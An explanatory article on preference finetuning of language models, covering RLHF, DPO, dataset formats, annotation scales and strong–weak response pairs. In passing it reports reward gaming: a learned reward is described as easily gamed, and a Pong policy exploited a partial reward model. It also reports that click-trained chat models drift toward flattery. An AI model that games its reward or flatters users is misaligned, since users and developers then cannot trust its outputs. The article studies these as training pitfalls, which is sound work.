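# Finetuning language models on preferred and rejected responses

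## Where comparison training fits in making a language model

Preference finetuning trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, the text that a user or developer gives the model. In each pair, the response that a person (or a stand-in for a person) judged better is called the *chosen* response, and the other is called the *rejected* response. Training makes responses like the chosen ones more probable and responses like the rejected ones less probable. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Developers usually apply preference finetuning late, to a model that can already write fluently and follow instructions.

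### From tokens to the probability of a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The vocabulary in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), for instance, has 200,019 entries. To produce a response, the software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a special token that marks the end.

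The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token and $\pi$ for the model. Then

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),\qquad \log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the response is "It is Paris." If the model gives the four tokens and the end marker probabilities of 0.4, 0.9, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, the response has probability 0.25 and log-probability −1.40. Real responses are much longer. Three hundred tokens at 0.7 each multiply to about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷, which is too small for single-precision arithmetic, while their logarithms add up to about −107. So practitioners work with log-probabilities. Regardless of quality, longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities because each extra token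 adds another negative term.

A model can compute the probability of a response it didn't write. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can feed in text by a person or another model and read off the probability of each token given the tokens before it. This makes it possible to train on a fixed collection of responses.

### Imitation first, then comparison

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, with 30 trillion tokens in the main phase for Microsoft AI's model. The objective is to predict the next token of existing documents, so a pretrained model continues documents. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive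 order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

Supervised finetuning (SFT) is the first part of that work. Developers collect example responses to many prompts, and training raises the log-probability of each response, token by token. The model learns the format of a reply and a good deal about following instructions. Some developers rely on SFT for much more. Amazon's Rufus-Air team, for example, treats it as the stage that builds broad capability, which later stages refine.

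Imitation has some drawbacks, though. The SFT loss can treat minor and serious errors alike, which Sharma's Stanford lecture, *The Post-Training Frontier*, illustrates with the sentence "Avatar is a fantasy TV show". A model that puts probability on "adventure" instead of "fantasy" is making a small slip, while one that puts it on "musical" is making a false statement. The loss depends only on the probability of "fantasy", so it penalizes both errors equally. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) raises the same objection about made-up facts and harmless synonyms, and adds that the objective pushes the model to reproduce every example, including bad ones. And a request like Sharma's "story about a dog and her pet grasshopper" has no right answer to imitate.

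Unlike supervised finetuning (SFT), preference training gives feedback on whole responses. Each comparison includes a rejected response as well as a preferred one, so it gives the model evidence about what to avoid. SFT can't provide this evidence because it trains the model to copy every example.

### Why people compare

Language models are trained on comparisons because nobody has a formula for the quality of a response such as a helpful explanation or a tactful email. If there were one, reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn a higher numerical reward, could use it directly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) faced the same problem earlier in robotics. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. It is unclear how to write a reward for a backflip in terms of joint positions and velocities,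 and a person can't demonstrate one with the robot's body. But almost anyone can watch two clips and pick the one that looks more like a backflip.

Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, and it takes less time. A labeller who would need half an hour to write a good answer may need only a few minutes to choose between two. Comparing also doesn't require labellers to agree on a scale, whereas two people scoring the same news summary out of ten may give it 4.1 and 6.6, with no shared idea of what the numbers mean. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robotics tasks.

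The advantage holds only when the judge can see what matters. In the Atari game Qbert, the same researchers' method never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, and they suspected that the short clips were confusing to watch. A labeller comparing two long legal arguments may have similar difficulty judging them.

### Policy, reference model and KL divergence

Some of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, written $\pi(y\mid x)$ above. The *reference model*, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the starting model, which is usually the output of SFT. The policy is identical to the reference model at first, and training then changes it.

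The standard measure of how far it has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The divergence is the average log ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's, taken over responses drawn from the policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If only two responses were possible, and the reference model gave each a probability of 0.5 while the policy gave them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence would be $0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2$, or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two models in this example gives about 0.51 nats, so their order matters. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Because the average is over the policy's responses, the divergence is large when the policy often writes responses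 the reference model would almost never write.

Developers use this quantity as a penalty. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted β times the log-ratio inside the brackets from each response's reward, where β sets the penalty's strength. They used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep its outputs close to the kind of text for which the reward had some basis in human judgement.

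### Two routes from pairs to a changed model

In one route, RLHF, developers first use the pairs to train a *reward model*, a second network that gives every response a single score. Training usually assumes that the difference between two scores determines the chance that one response beats the other (the Bradley–Terry model). The policy then generates fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable, while the KL penalty holds the policy near the reference model. The other route, whose best-known form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses neither a separate reward model nor fresh responses. DPO computes the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy and the reference model, and trains the policy with a single loss that favours the chosen response. According to Sharma, RLHF works very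 well when tuned carefully but is expensive and hard to get right, while DPO is simple but doesn't learn from responses the policy generates during training.

### Backflips and summaries

Neither of the two early experiments behind the modern method involved a chatbot, but the amounts of feedback they used are still useful to know. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and each comparison typically took three to five seconds. They trained a reward model on the answers while the policy was learning from it. With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots nearly matched the results of ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons, the method matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some Atari games and did clearly worse on others. Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than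 an hour. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

The experiments also showed that feedback can stop too early. When all the comparisons were collected at the start of training, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. This happened because the policy was maximising a reward model that had learned only part of the goal.

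Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to language by training models to summarise Reddit posts in under 48 tokens. Others had tried this before, with smaller models and labellers who often disagreed with the researchers. Their public dataset holds 64,832 comparisons between summaries. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned on comparisons to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT-only model ten times the size. Some of the gain came from length, because the tuned models wrote longer summaries, which cover more. Correcting for length reduced the preference for the tuned models by about five percentage points, but people still chose the summaries of the largest one, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time. That model also wrote news summaries nearly as good as the human references without any training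 on news, which is decent evidence that the model learned something from the comparisons that applies beyond Reddit posts.

### The stage in 2026

OpenAI's InstructGPT turned the same steps into a general recipe for assistants in 2022, and for a while "post-training", the name for everything after pretraining, more or less meant RLHF. That has since changed, as Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. Open recipes of 2024 used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result, such as whether an answer matches the known solution or code passes its tests. In 2025, DeepSeek's R1 made that last step the centrepiece. In 2026, many developers train a set of specialist models and merge them into one.

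Rubrics provide a third kind of reward, between preferences and automatic checks. A rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, and an AI judge marks a response on each of them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this extends reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but depends heavily on the judge. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but need preference data and can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but need outcomes that a program can check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions beat using either alone.

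Preference training is still part of this arrangement, but its place in NVIDIA's pipeline changed within a year. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (April 2026), RLHF is a separate stage after two rounds of reinforcement learning on checkable and software-engineering tasks, and is meant to improve instruction following, robustness and "overall interaction quality". By *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026), NVIDIA had redesigned the pipeline around specialist teachers. The student model writes its own responses, and training reduces its KL divergence from the relevant teacher, token by token. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) has an "alignment teacher" for chat, which NVIDIA trained mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data. Even this RLHF is hard to classify, because its reward is an average of scores on separate rubrics. At Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept the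 older layout in *Rufus-Air*. They put RLHF last of eight stages because a learned reward is the easiest kind to game.

Microsoft AI gives one of the few direct figures for the size of the preference-trained part of a model. The company trained three specialists, one for science and competitive coding, one for agentic work (using tools over many steps) and one for helpfulness and safety, then combined them by using SFT on their outputs. The helpfulness and safety material made up 33% of the examples but only 2% of the tokens, because solutions to technical problems are much longer. The company then used light reinforcement learning to improve safety and style and reduce needless refusals. Figures like these come from developers who publish their recipes, but Chang and colleagues complain that most post-training reports leave out details another team would need.

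Training still depends on preferences for roughly the qualities that can't be checked, such as whether a reply is helpful overall, whether its tone suits the person, how dense it is, and whether a story is any good. Microsoft AI uses a program to check instructions such as "use fewer than 10 words", and AI judges to assess factual accuracy and adherence to its style guide. For general quality, it uses a reward model that it trained only on human preference data. This model is still needed alongside rubrics because the AI judges tended to make responses longer and more heavily formatted, which Microsoft AI countered with the human-preference reward and automatic checks.

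However, human preference was a poor guide to safety. In an audit at Microsoft AI, the reward model gave at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8% of the responses that broke the company's safety policy. The company therefore gives any such response the minimum reward, no matter how well it is written.

These techniques are now also used on tasks where correctness, rather than anyone's preference, determines which response is chosen. For *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a model that handles images and video as well as text, NVIDIA followed SFT directly with DPO on vision tasks. In each pair, the chosen response had the correct outcome and the rejected one did not.

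## What a preference comparison records

A dataset stores each preference pair as one record. The record needs only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, but developers often add other fields to help them find bad judgements later. *Instructions and Alignment (II)* (O'Connor, 2025) shows a slightly adapted example from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022.

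| Field | In the HH-RLHF example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "I've heard garlic is a great natural antibiotic. Does it help with colds?" | Context for both responses |
| Chosen response | "It can be helpful against colds, but may make you stink." | The text to make more probable |
| Rejected response | "It might be one of the best natural antibiotics out there", so it would probably help | The text to make less probable |
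| Annotator | Not in the public file | Finding people whose judgements are unreliable |
| Strength of preference | Not in the public file | Telling clear wins from narrow ones |
| Source model | Not in the public file | Checking whether one model's style always wins |
| Reason | Not in the public file | Auditing what annotators rewarded |

The public HH-RLHF file has one column of chosen text and one of rejected text, with no separate prompt field. Both texts begin with the same conversation. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a guide to the training library TRL, recommends storing the prompt separately. TRL can also recover a missing prompt by taking the longest beginning that the two texts share, as Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* explains, but on plain text this can include words from the responses. Both garlic responses start with "It", so that word would end up in the prompt.

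Newer datasets record more about each comparison. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, collected 40,476 samples, each with three to five annotators who rated how strongly they preferred one response and explained why in a sentence or two. So far the explanations have been more useful for auditing than for training. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained to write out the reason before naming the better response scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, while a version that only named the better response scored 90.0.

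### "Chosen" means better than the alternative

The label "chosen" means a response was preferred to one particular alternative. Both responses may be good or both wrong. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that models can still learn from such pairs if the labels are sound, since one wrong answer can be clearer or less wrong than another.

Chosen responses in HH-RLHF are often inaccurate. *Wait, that's not an option* (2024) reports that annotators checked 50 examples from a filtered part of the dataset and found over 40% of the chosen answers incorrect. The sample is too small and selective to estimate the error rate for the whole dataset, but it shows that chosen responses can't be assumed to be correct.

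The label is also a poor guide to safety. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini classed 87.2% of the rejected responses in 49,388 HH-RLHF pairs as safe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where annotators marked the safer of two responses, it classed 82.2% of the chosen ones as unsafe. In one HH-RLHF pair, the chosen response is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a refusal to give out Senator Warren's home address. A developer who assumed that chosen responses are safe would train the model against a sensible refusal.

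### Binary choices, strength scales and ties

A binary choice is quick to make, and standard training methods can use it directly, but it doesn't record how much better the chosen response is. In another of O'Connor's examples, the question is what malaria is. The chosen response gives a definition from a public health page, and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." The chosen response is a much clearer winner here than in the garlic example, but both comparisons are recorded the same way.

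Strength scales record how strongly an annotator prefers one response to the other. A 5-point scale has two degrees of preference on each side and a tie in the middle. An 8-point scale has four degrees on each side and no tie, so the annotator has to pick a winner. According to Lambert, Anthropic used an 8-point scale. But Anthropic reports in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that it dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and treated the rest as equal binary choices.

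Discarding preference strengths may reduce accuracy somewhat. Reward models that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained without them scored 91.5 on RewardBench. Multiplying each pair's loss by its strength, from 1 to 3, raised the score to 92.7. Requiring a wider score gap for stronger preferences didn't help, so the benefit depends on how training uses the strengths. Strengths can also differ between groups of annotators for reasons unrelated to the responses. In the 2025 dataset, one vendor's annotators mostly gave firm judgements, while another's mostly hedged. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that either the vendors' training or easier prompts caused the difference.

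Both NVIDIA datasets use a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero, plus an option for "neither response is valid". NVIDIA left out ties to stop annotators from avoiding a choice, but averaging the scores still produced ties. If two annotators slightly prefer response 1 and a third slightly prefers response 2, their scores are −1, −1 and 1, and the average rounds to zero. The average rounded to zero for 22% of the samples in the 2024 dataset, and NVIDIA excluded those samples from reward model training.

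Discarding ties wastes paid annotation and loses evidence that two responses are about equally good. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) makes this argument and replaces the Bradley–Terry model with older extensions that give ties their own probability. However, there is little human data to test this on, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) lists the lack of human-annotated datasets with ties as a limitation of its experiments.

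### Rankings and ratings

An annotator who has read the prompt can rank several responses at once, which yields more pairs for the effort. Suppose the ranking of four responses is A, B, C, D, from best to worst. It implies six pairs: A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D. In general, $K$ responses give

$$\binom{K}{2}=\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so nine responses give 36. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt.

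The results of the six pairs depend on one another. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, the other three results follow. Four responses have only 24 possible rankings, whereas six independent binary choices could come out in 64 ways. Each response also appears in three pairs, so if the annotator misread A, three labels may be wrong. Training a reward model on those pairs separately also repeats A's text three times, which increases the risk that the model memorises it.

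*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that shuffling all the comparison pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass. OpenAI instead processed all the pairs from each prompt together and averaged their losses. Lambert notes that without this averaging, prompts with more responses would count for more; a prompt with nine responses would have six times the weight of one with four. Grouping also takes less compute, because the model processes each response only once.

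Another remedy is to leave out pairs that other pairs already imply. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) did this for its reward models, which score research hypotheses, after training on the full set gave accuracy near 90% on the training data but below 60% on the test data.

Annotators can also pick the best of several responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), they chose from sets of four. This is less work than ranking all four, but it gives only three pairs, all with the same winner, and doesn't record how the annotator would order the other three responses.

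With ratings, annotators score each response separately and the developer makes pairs afterwards. In the UltraFeedback dataset, for example, the highest-rated response was paired with a random lower-rated one. Unlike comparisons, ratings show how good each response is, so scores of 1 and 2 out of 5 mean that both are bad. Ratings can also cover several qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, but they miss small differences. In the 2024 NVIDIA dataset, annotators rated both responses and then compared them. When the helpfulness ratings were equal, the annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases. A developer with only the ratings would have to treat these as ties. In early experiments, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also got weaker Bradley–Terry reward models from ratings converted into pairs than from direct comparisons.

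### Conversations with several turns

When a comparison comes from a conversation, the prompt field contains everything before the two responses. Anthropic's crowdworkers saw two responses at each turn and picked one, and the conversation continued from it. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons, which developers can split into four records. The prompt of the third record contains the first two user messages, the response the crowdworker picked after each, and the third user message. It omits the responses rejected in earlier turns. Because the four records share so much text, they are no more independent than pairs from a ranking.

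During training, the software masks the prompt, including all earlier turns. The model still processes the masked tokens as context, but only the tokens of the two final responses count towards the loss. In the standard DPO loss, the prompt would cancel out even without the mask because both responses follow the same prompt. The mask matters when a developer adds a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response, since the model would otherwise learn to write the user's messages too.

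The choice of which response to continue a conversation from affects which situations the data cover. In the red-teaming part of HH-RLHF, crowdworkers tried to draw out harmful replies and picked the *more harmful* response at each turn, so their pick is the rejected response in harmlessness training. Conversations continued from the more harmful response, which made them increasingly harmful. Anthropic's researchers believe this made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and they recommend continuing from the better response.

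NVIDIA's annotators compared only the last turn of each conversation. Many of the source conversations contained replies from ChatGPT, so the team replaced these with replies from other models. Using existing conversations makes collection simpler because nobody has to chat with a live model, but a user's follow-up message may not fit the new reply before it. In live collection, people who judge responses to their own prompts may favor the ones that agree with them. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the responses.

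### Pairs from a checkable constraint

Developers can create some preference pairs without an annotator. In Lambert's example, a developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish, once with the constraint "Start each sentence with the letter g" and once without it. The poem that follows the constraint becomes the chosen response, and the other becomes the rejected one. The prompt field must contain the constraint for both responses, or the label would make no sense.

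These pairs are easy to make, and a program can confirm the label by checking the first letter of each sentence. It should check both poems, since the unconstrained one might satisfy the rule by chance. The label doesn't record which poem is better, so a dataset made only of such pairs would teach a model little about writing beyond how to follow constraints.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Users of a chatbot usually see one response and may click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Each click produces a record with a prompt, one response and a true-or-false label. Some training methods, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), use these records directly. The data are plentiful and come from real use, but there is no second response to the same prompt for comparison, so a response may seem bad only because the question was hard.

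With enough data this matters less. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), reward models trained on single labels did worse at ranking responses than models trained on pairs, but the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 samples. That experiment doesn't settle whether the clicks measure the right thing. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in a live product, describes several distortions:

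- Users often skip the button after a clarifying question and click it after the final answer, so a model trained on the clicks favours long answers over asking.
- Many clicks come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative labels differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict the label from the type of request.
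- The user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the prediction more than it should.

The team therefore stopped using these signals as a direct reward for reinforcement learning and kept them as an extra score for ranking candidate responses.

TRL can split a preference pair into two single-label records, marking the chosen response true and the rejected one false. This loses the comparison. If both responses were wrong, the better one is still marked true, which means "good".

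### Checks before training

Even widely used files contain obvious faults. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, used GPT-4 to audit about 76,000 training pairs from HH-RLHF. They removed 54 with an empty response, 548 with two identical responses, 634 with a toxic chosen response and 2,368 in which GPT-4 split evenly over the winner. A basic inspection should cover the following:

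- *Duplicates and empty text.* Remove pairs with an empty response or two identical ones, and repeated records. Keep all pairs from one prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data. OpenAI went further with InstructGPT and split by user.
- *Label direction.* Read a few dozen records by hand. A negative score means that response 1 won in NVIDIA's files, and a conversion script that gets this backwards reverses every pair.
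- *Truncation.* According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, TRL by default cuts each sequence to 1,024 tokens and keeps the start. A long prompt can therefore leave almost nothing of either response. At roughly four characters per token, a HelpSteer3 record of average length already exceeds the limit. One alternative is to drop long records, as researchers did with HH-RLHF samples over 512 tokens for *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).
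- *Chat templates.* A chat template adds the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. TRL applies it automatically to records stored as lists of messages. HH-RLHF is plain text that labels the speakers "Human" and "Assistant", so it needs converting first. Print some finished examples and confirm that the markers appear once and match the ones from SFT.
- *Giveaways.* Compare the length and formatting of the two columns. HH-RLHF's chosen responses average 82 tokens and its rejected ones 74, by the count in *RLHF Workflow* (2024). In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out, the chosen responses put the answer in a box and the rejected ones put it under a heading, so a reward model could pick the winner without checking any mathematics.

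## Choosing which two responses to compare

A developer with a set of prompts needs two responses to each one before anyone can judge them. There are three common ways to get them:

- *From the model being trained.* Responses that come from the policy, or from a close earlier version of it, are on-policy data.
- *From a pool of other models.* A person or an AI judge then picks the winner. UltraFeedback's responses came from such a pool.
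- *From one stronger and one weaker model.* The stronger model's response automatically becomes the chosen one, so nobody has to judge the pair.

Responses from other models are off-policy. Developers can generate them once and reuse them for many models, but the responses may be very different from what any particular model would write.

### Why a model's own responses help

Suppose a model invents a citation in 30% of its responses to legal questions. If it writes two responses to such a question, there is a 42% chance that exactly one of them contains an invented citation (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). A careful judge will usually prefer the response without one, and training then lowers the probability of a fault the model actually has. Pairs from other models may never contain this fault, or may be full of faults that this model rarely commits, and making those even rarer changes almost nothing that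 a user will see.

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove that, in an idealised setting, DPO doesn't change the probability of a response that can't occur in the comparisons. In real networks, though, training on one response also shifts the probabilities of similar ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the policy's responses look less and less like off-policy training pairs as training proceeds, which is why some developers keep generating new pairs from the current policy.

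In the citation example, on-policy data fails if the model invents a citation every time, because both responses then have the same fault and comparing them can't correct it. A weak model may need to be trained on good responses that it would never write itself.

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on several older models. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, and the same AI judge labelled both the off-policy and on-policy pairs. The scores below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test that uses an AI judge and corrects for response length.

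| Starting model | Before | After off-policy pairs | After on-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B after SFT | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| The same Zephyr after a round of off-policy pairs | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Zephyr gained more from other models' responses at first and more from its own later. Variety seems to have mattered at the start. When Sun and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback's responses with ones from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the new responses were better on average but less varied, and Zephyr gained only 5.4 points instead of 12.7.

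They also propose a test that a developer can run before training. For each prompt, a judge compares two of the model's own responses with two off-policy ones, which makes four comparisons. If the model's own responses win more than half, on-policy pairs should work better. Llama-3's responses won 62%, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, which matches the table. The test failed once, after Zephyr had a round of on-policy training. Its responses won 58%, but off-policy pairs still gave the larger gain.

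### Weak responses preferred to weaker ones

Both of these approaches need a judge. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used neither a judge nor any response better than the model could already write. They hypothesize that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses (the delta) even when both are weak. Preference training on such pairs can then improve the model, while SFT on the same chosen responses does nothing or makes it worse.

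The first test of this used the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to count. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per response.

| Training | Bold sections per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

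SFT moved the model's number of headings towards the number in the examples. DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses, and continued until nearly every word was a heading. Reversed pairs had the opposite effect and pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost none, so the result came from the difference and not from DPO training in general. DPO can overshoot in this way because the pairs don't indicate how many headings are enough.

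A formula from Pan and colleagues helps to explain how a model can end up better than its data. If the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the model being trained answers some question correctly 70% of the time, the stronger generator 60% and the weaker one 50%, and the generators' responses don't differ in any other way. With β = 1, DPO multiplies the weight of correct responses by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and of incorrect ones by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1, the model is right 78% of the time, which is better than either generator. The 78% is an ideal that actual training never reaches.

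The effect also appeared on ordinary benchmarks. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or stronger. SFT on the remaining responses lowered the average score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it to 64.5. In another experiment, training the 8B model to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B model raised the average to 64.3, while reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2.

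Geng and colleagues' largest test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI after its SFT stage. The original Tülu 3 preference data used responses from models as large as 72B, judged by GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, which gave 264,806 pairs and avoided the cost of GPT-4o's judgements. Training on these pairs raised the model's average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. The 3B model that wrote the chosen responses scored only 57.5.

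That is effectively a tie, even though the data was much weaker. When GPT-4o judged the same weak pairs, its labels matched the size-based labels 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave 62.9, so using a judge brought no measurable benefit in this case.

### Where the difference misleads

Geng and colleagues also tested the limits of the method by pairing seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 in all 21 combinations. Performance rose with the gap in quality until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered too, but only up to roughly the level of the model being trained. Pan and colleagues consider it more important. In their experiments, raising the quality of the chosen responses consistently improved the result, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference.

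Training Tülu to prefer the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model left it worse than before, even though the chosen responses came from the stronger model. The probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell during these runs. The researchers suspect that training was suppressing rejected responses that were already much better than Tülu's own.

When pairs are labeled by model size, the larger model's response is preferred even if that model is worse at what the pair shows. For example, Qwen 2.5 3B resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) less well than the 1.5B model, scoring 57.6 against 71.1. After training on pairs of their responses, Tülu's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7, below the 79.1 it reached with the original preference data.

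A further problem is that two models differ in style as well as quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how much a stylistic habit gives away. If the stronger generator has the habit in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the weaker one in a share $p_r$, guessing the label from the habit alone succeeds with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

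If the stronger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the weaker one in 30%, a guess based only on bullet points identifies the stronger model's response 75% of the time, with ties broken at random. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because their habits stay the same. The ratio in Pan and colleagues' formula amplifies bullet points in the same way as correct answers.

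Curci and colleagues then replaced the responses in the preference data for a small open model, OLMo2-1B-SFT, with pairs from two fixed models. Training on the original data, which used many generators and an AI judge, raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while training on the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.14 on average. The policies trained on fixed pairs learned to tell chosen from rejected responses better than those trained on the judged data, but their benchmark scores didn't improve to match. On maths problems, a simple classifier using only formatting ranked chosen responses above rejected ones 83% of the time for one pair of generators and 100% for another.

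This is hard to reconcile with the Tülu result. Length may partly explain the difference. Qwen3-4B's chosen responses were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's rejected ones in 82% of Curci and colleagues' pairs, whereas the chosen responses in the Tülu experiment were slightly shorter on average. But Curci and colleagues' OLMo 2 pairs barely differed in length and still did badly. The benchmarks also differed. About a third of Tülu's total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, which Curci and colleagues didn't use, though Tülu also improved by 11 points on a maths test. Curci and colleagues also didn't try the Qwen 2.5 pair that worked for Tülu. The method seems to work for some combinations of generators and models, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

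Another result supports that caution. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 1.3 points lower on a question-answering test after it was finetuned to prefer a 7B search model's responses to those of the 3B version.

*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* checks size-based labels against known answers. The labels agree with the check in 84.5% to 89.1% of the agentic pairs where it can separate the two responses, but in only about 66% of the reasoning pairs. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model on pairs of maths solutions from a 4B model, in all four combinations of right and wrong. Every combination raised the model's score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one right. Most of what the model learned from these pairs was therefore something other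 than which answer was correct.

### Strong–weak pairs in released models

Developers have used the method in released models, usually alongside other data. For the instruction-following version of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI took chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B (*Olmo 3*, 2025). The institute also added pairs that a GPT model had judged, and pairs of conversations that differed only in the last turn. Some of those last turns came from the two Qwen models and others from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

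The larger Qwen model tended to write longer responses, so in the chat and multi-turn data the developers kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This removes length as an obvious shortcut but leaves differences in formatting and tone.

Hugging Face used the same two Qwen models for SmolLM3, a 3B model released in July 2025. SmolLM3 can answer directly or reason at length first. Hugging Face used the Tülu 3 preference data for direct answers and the strong–weak pairs for reasoning, where little preference data existed.

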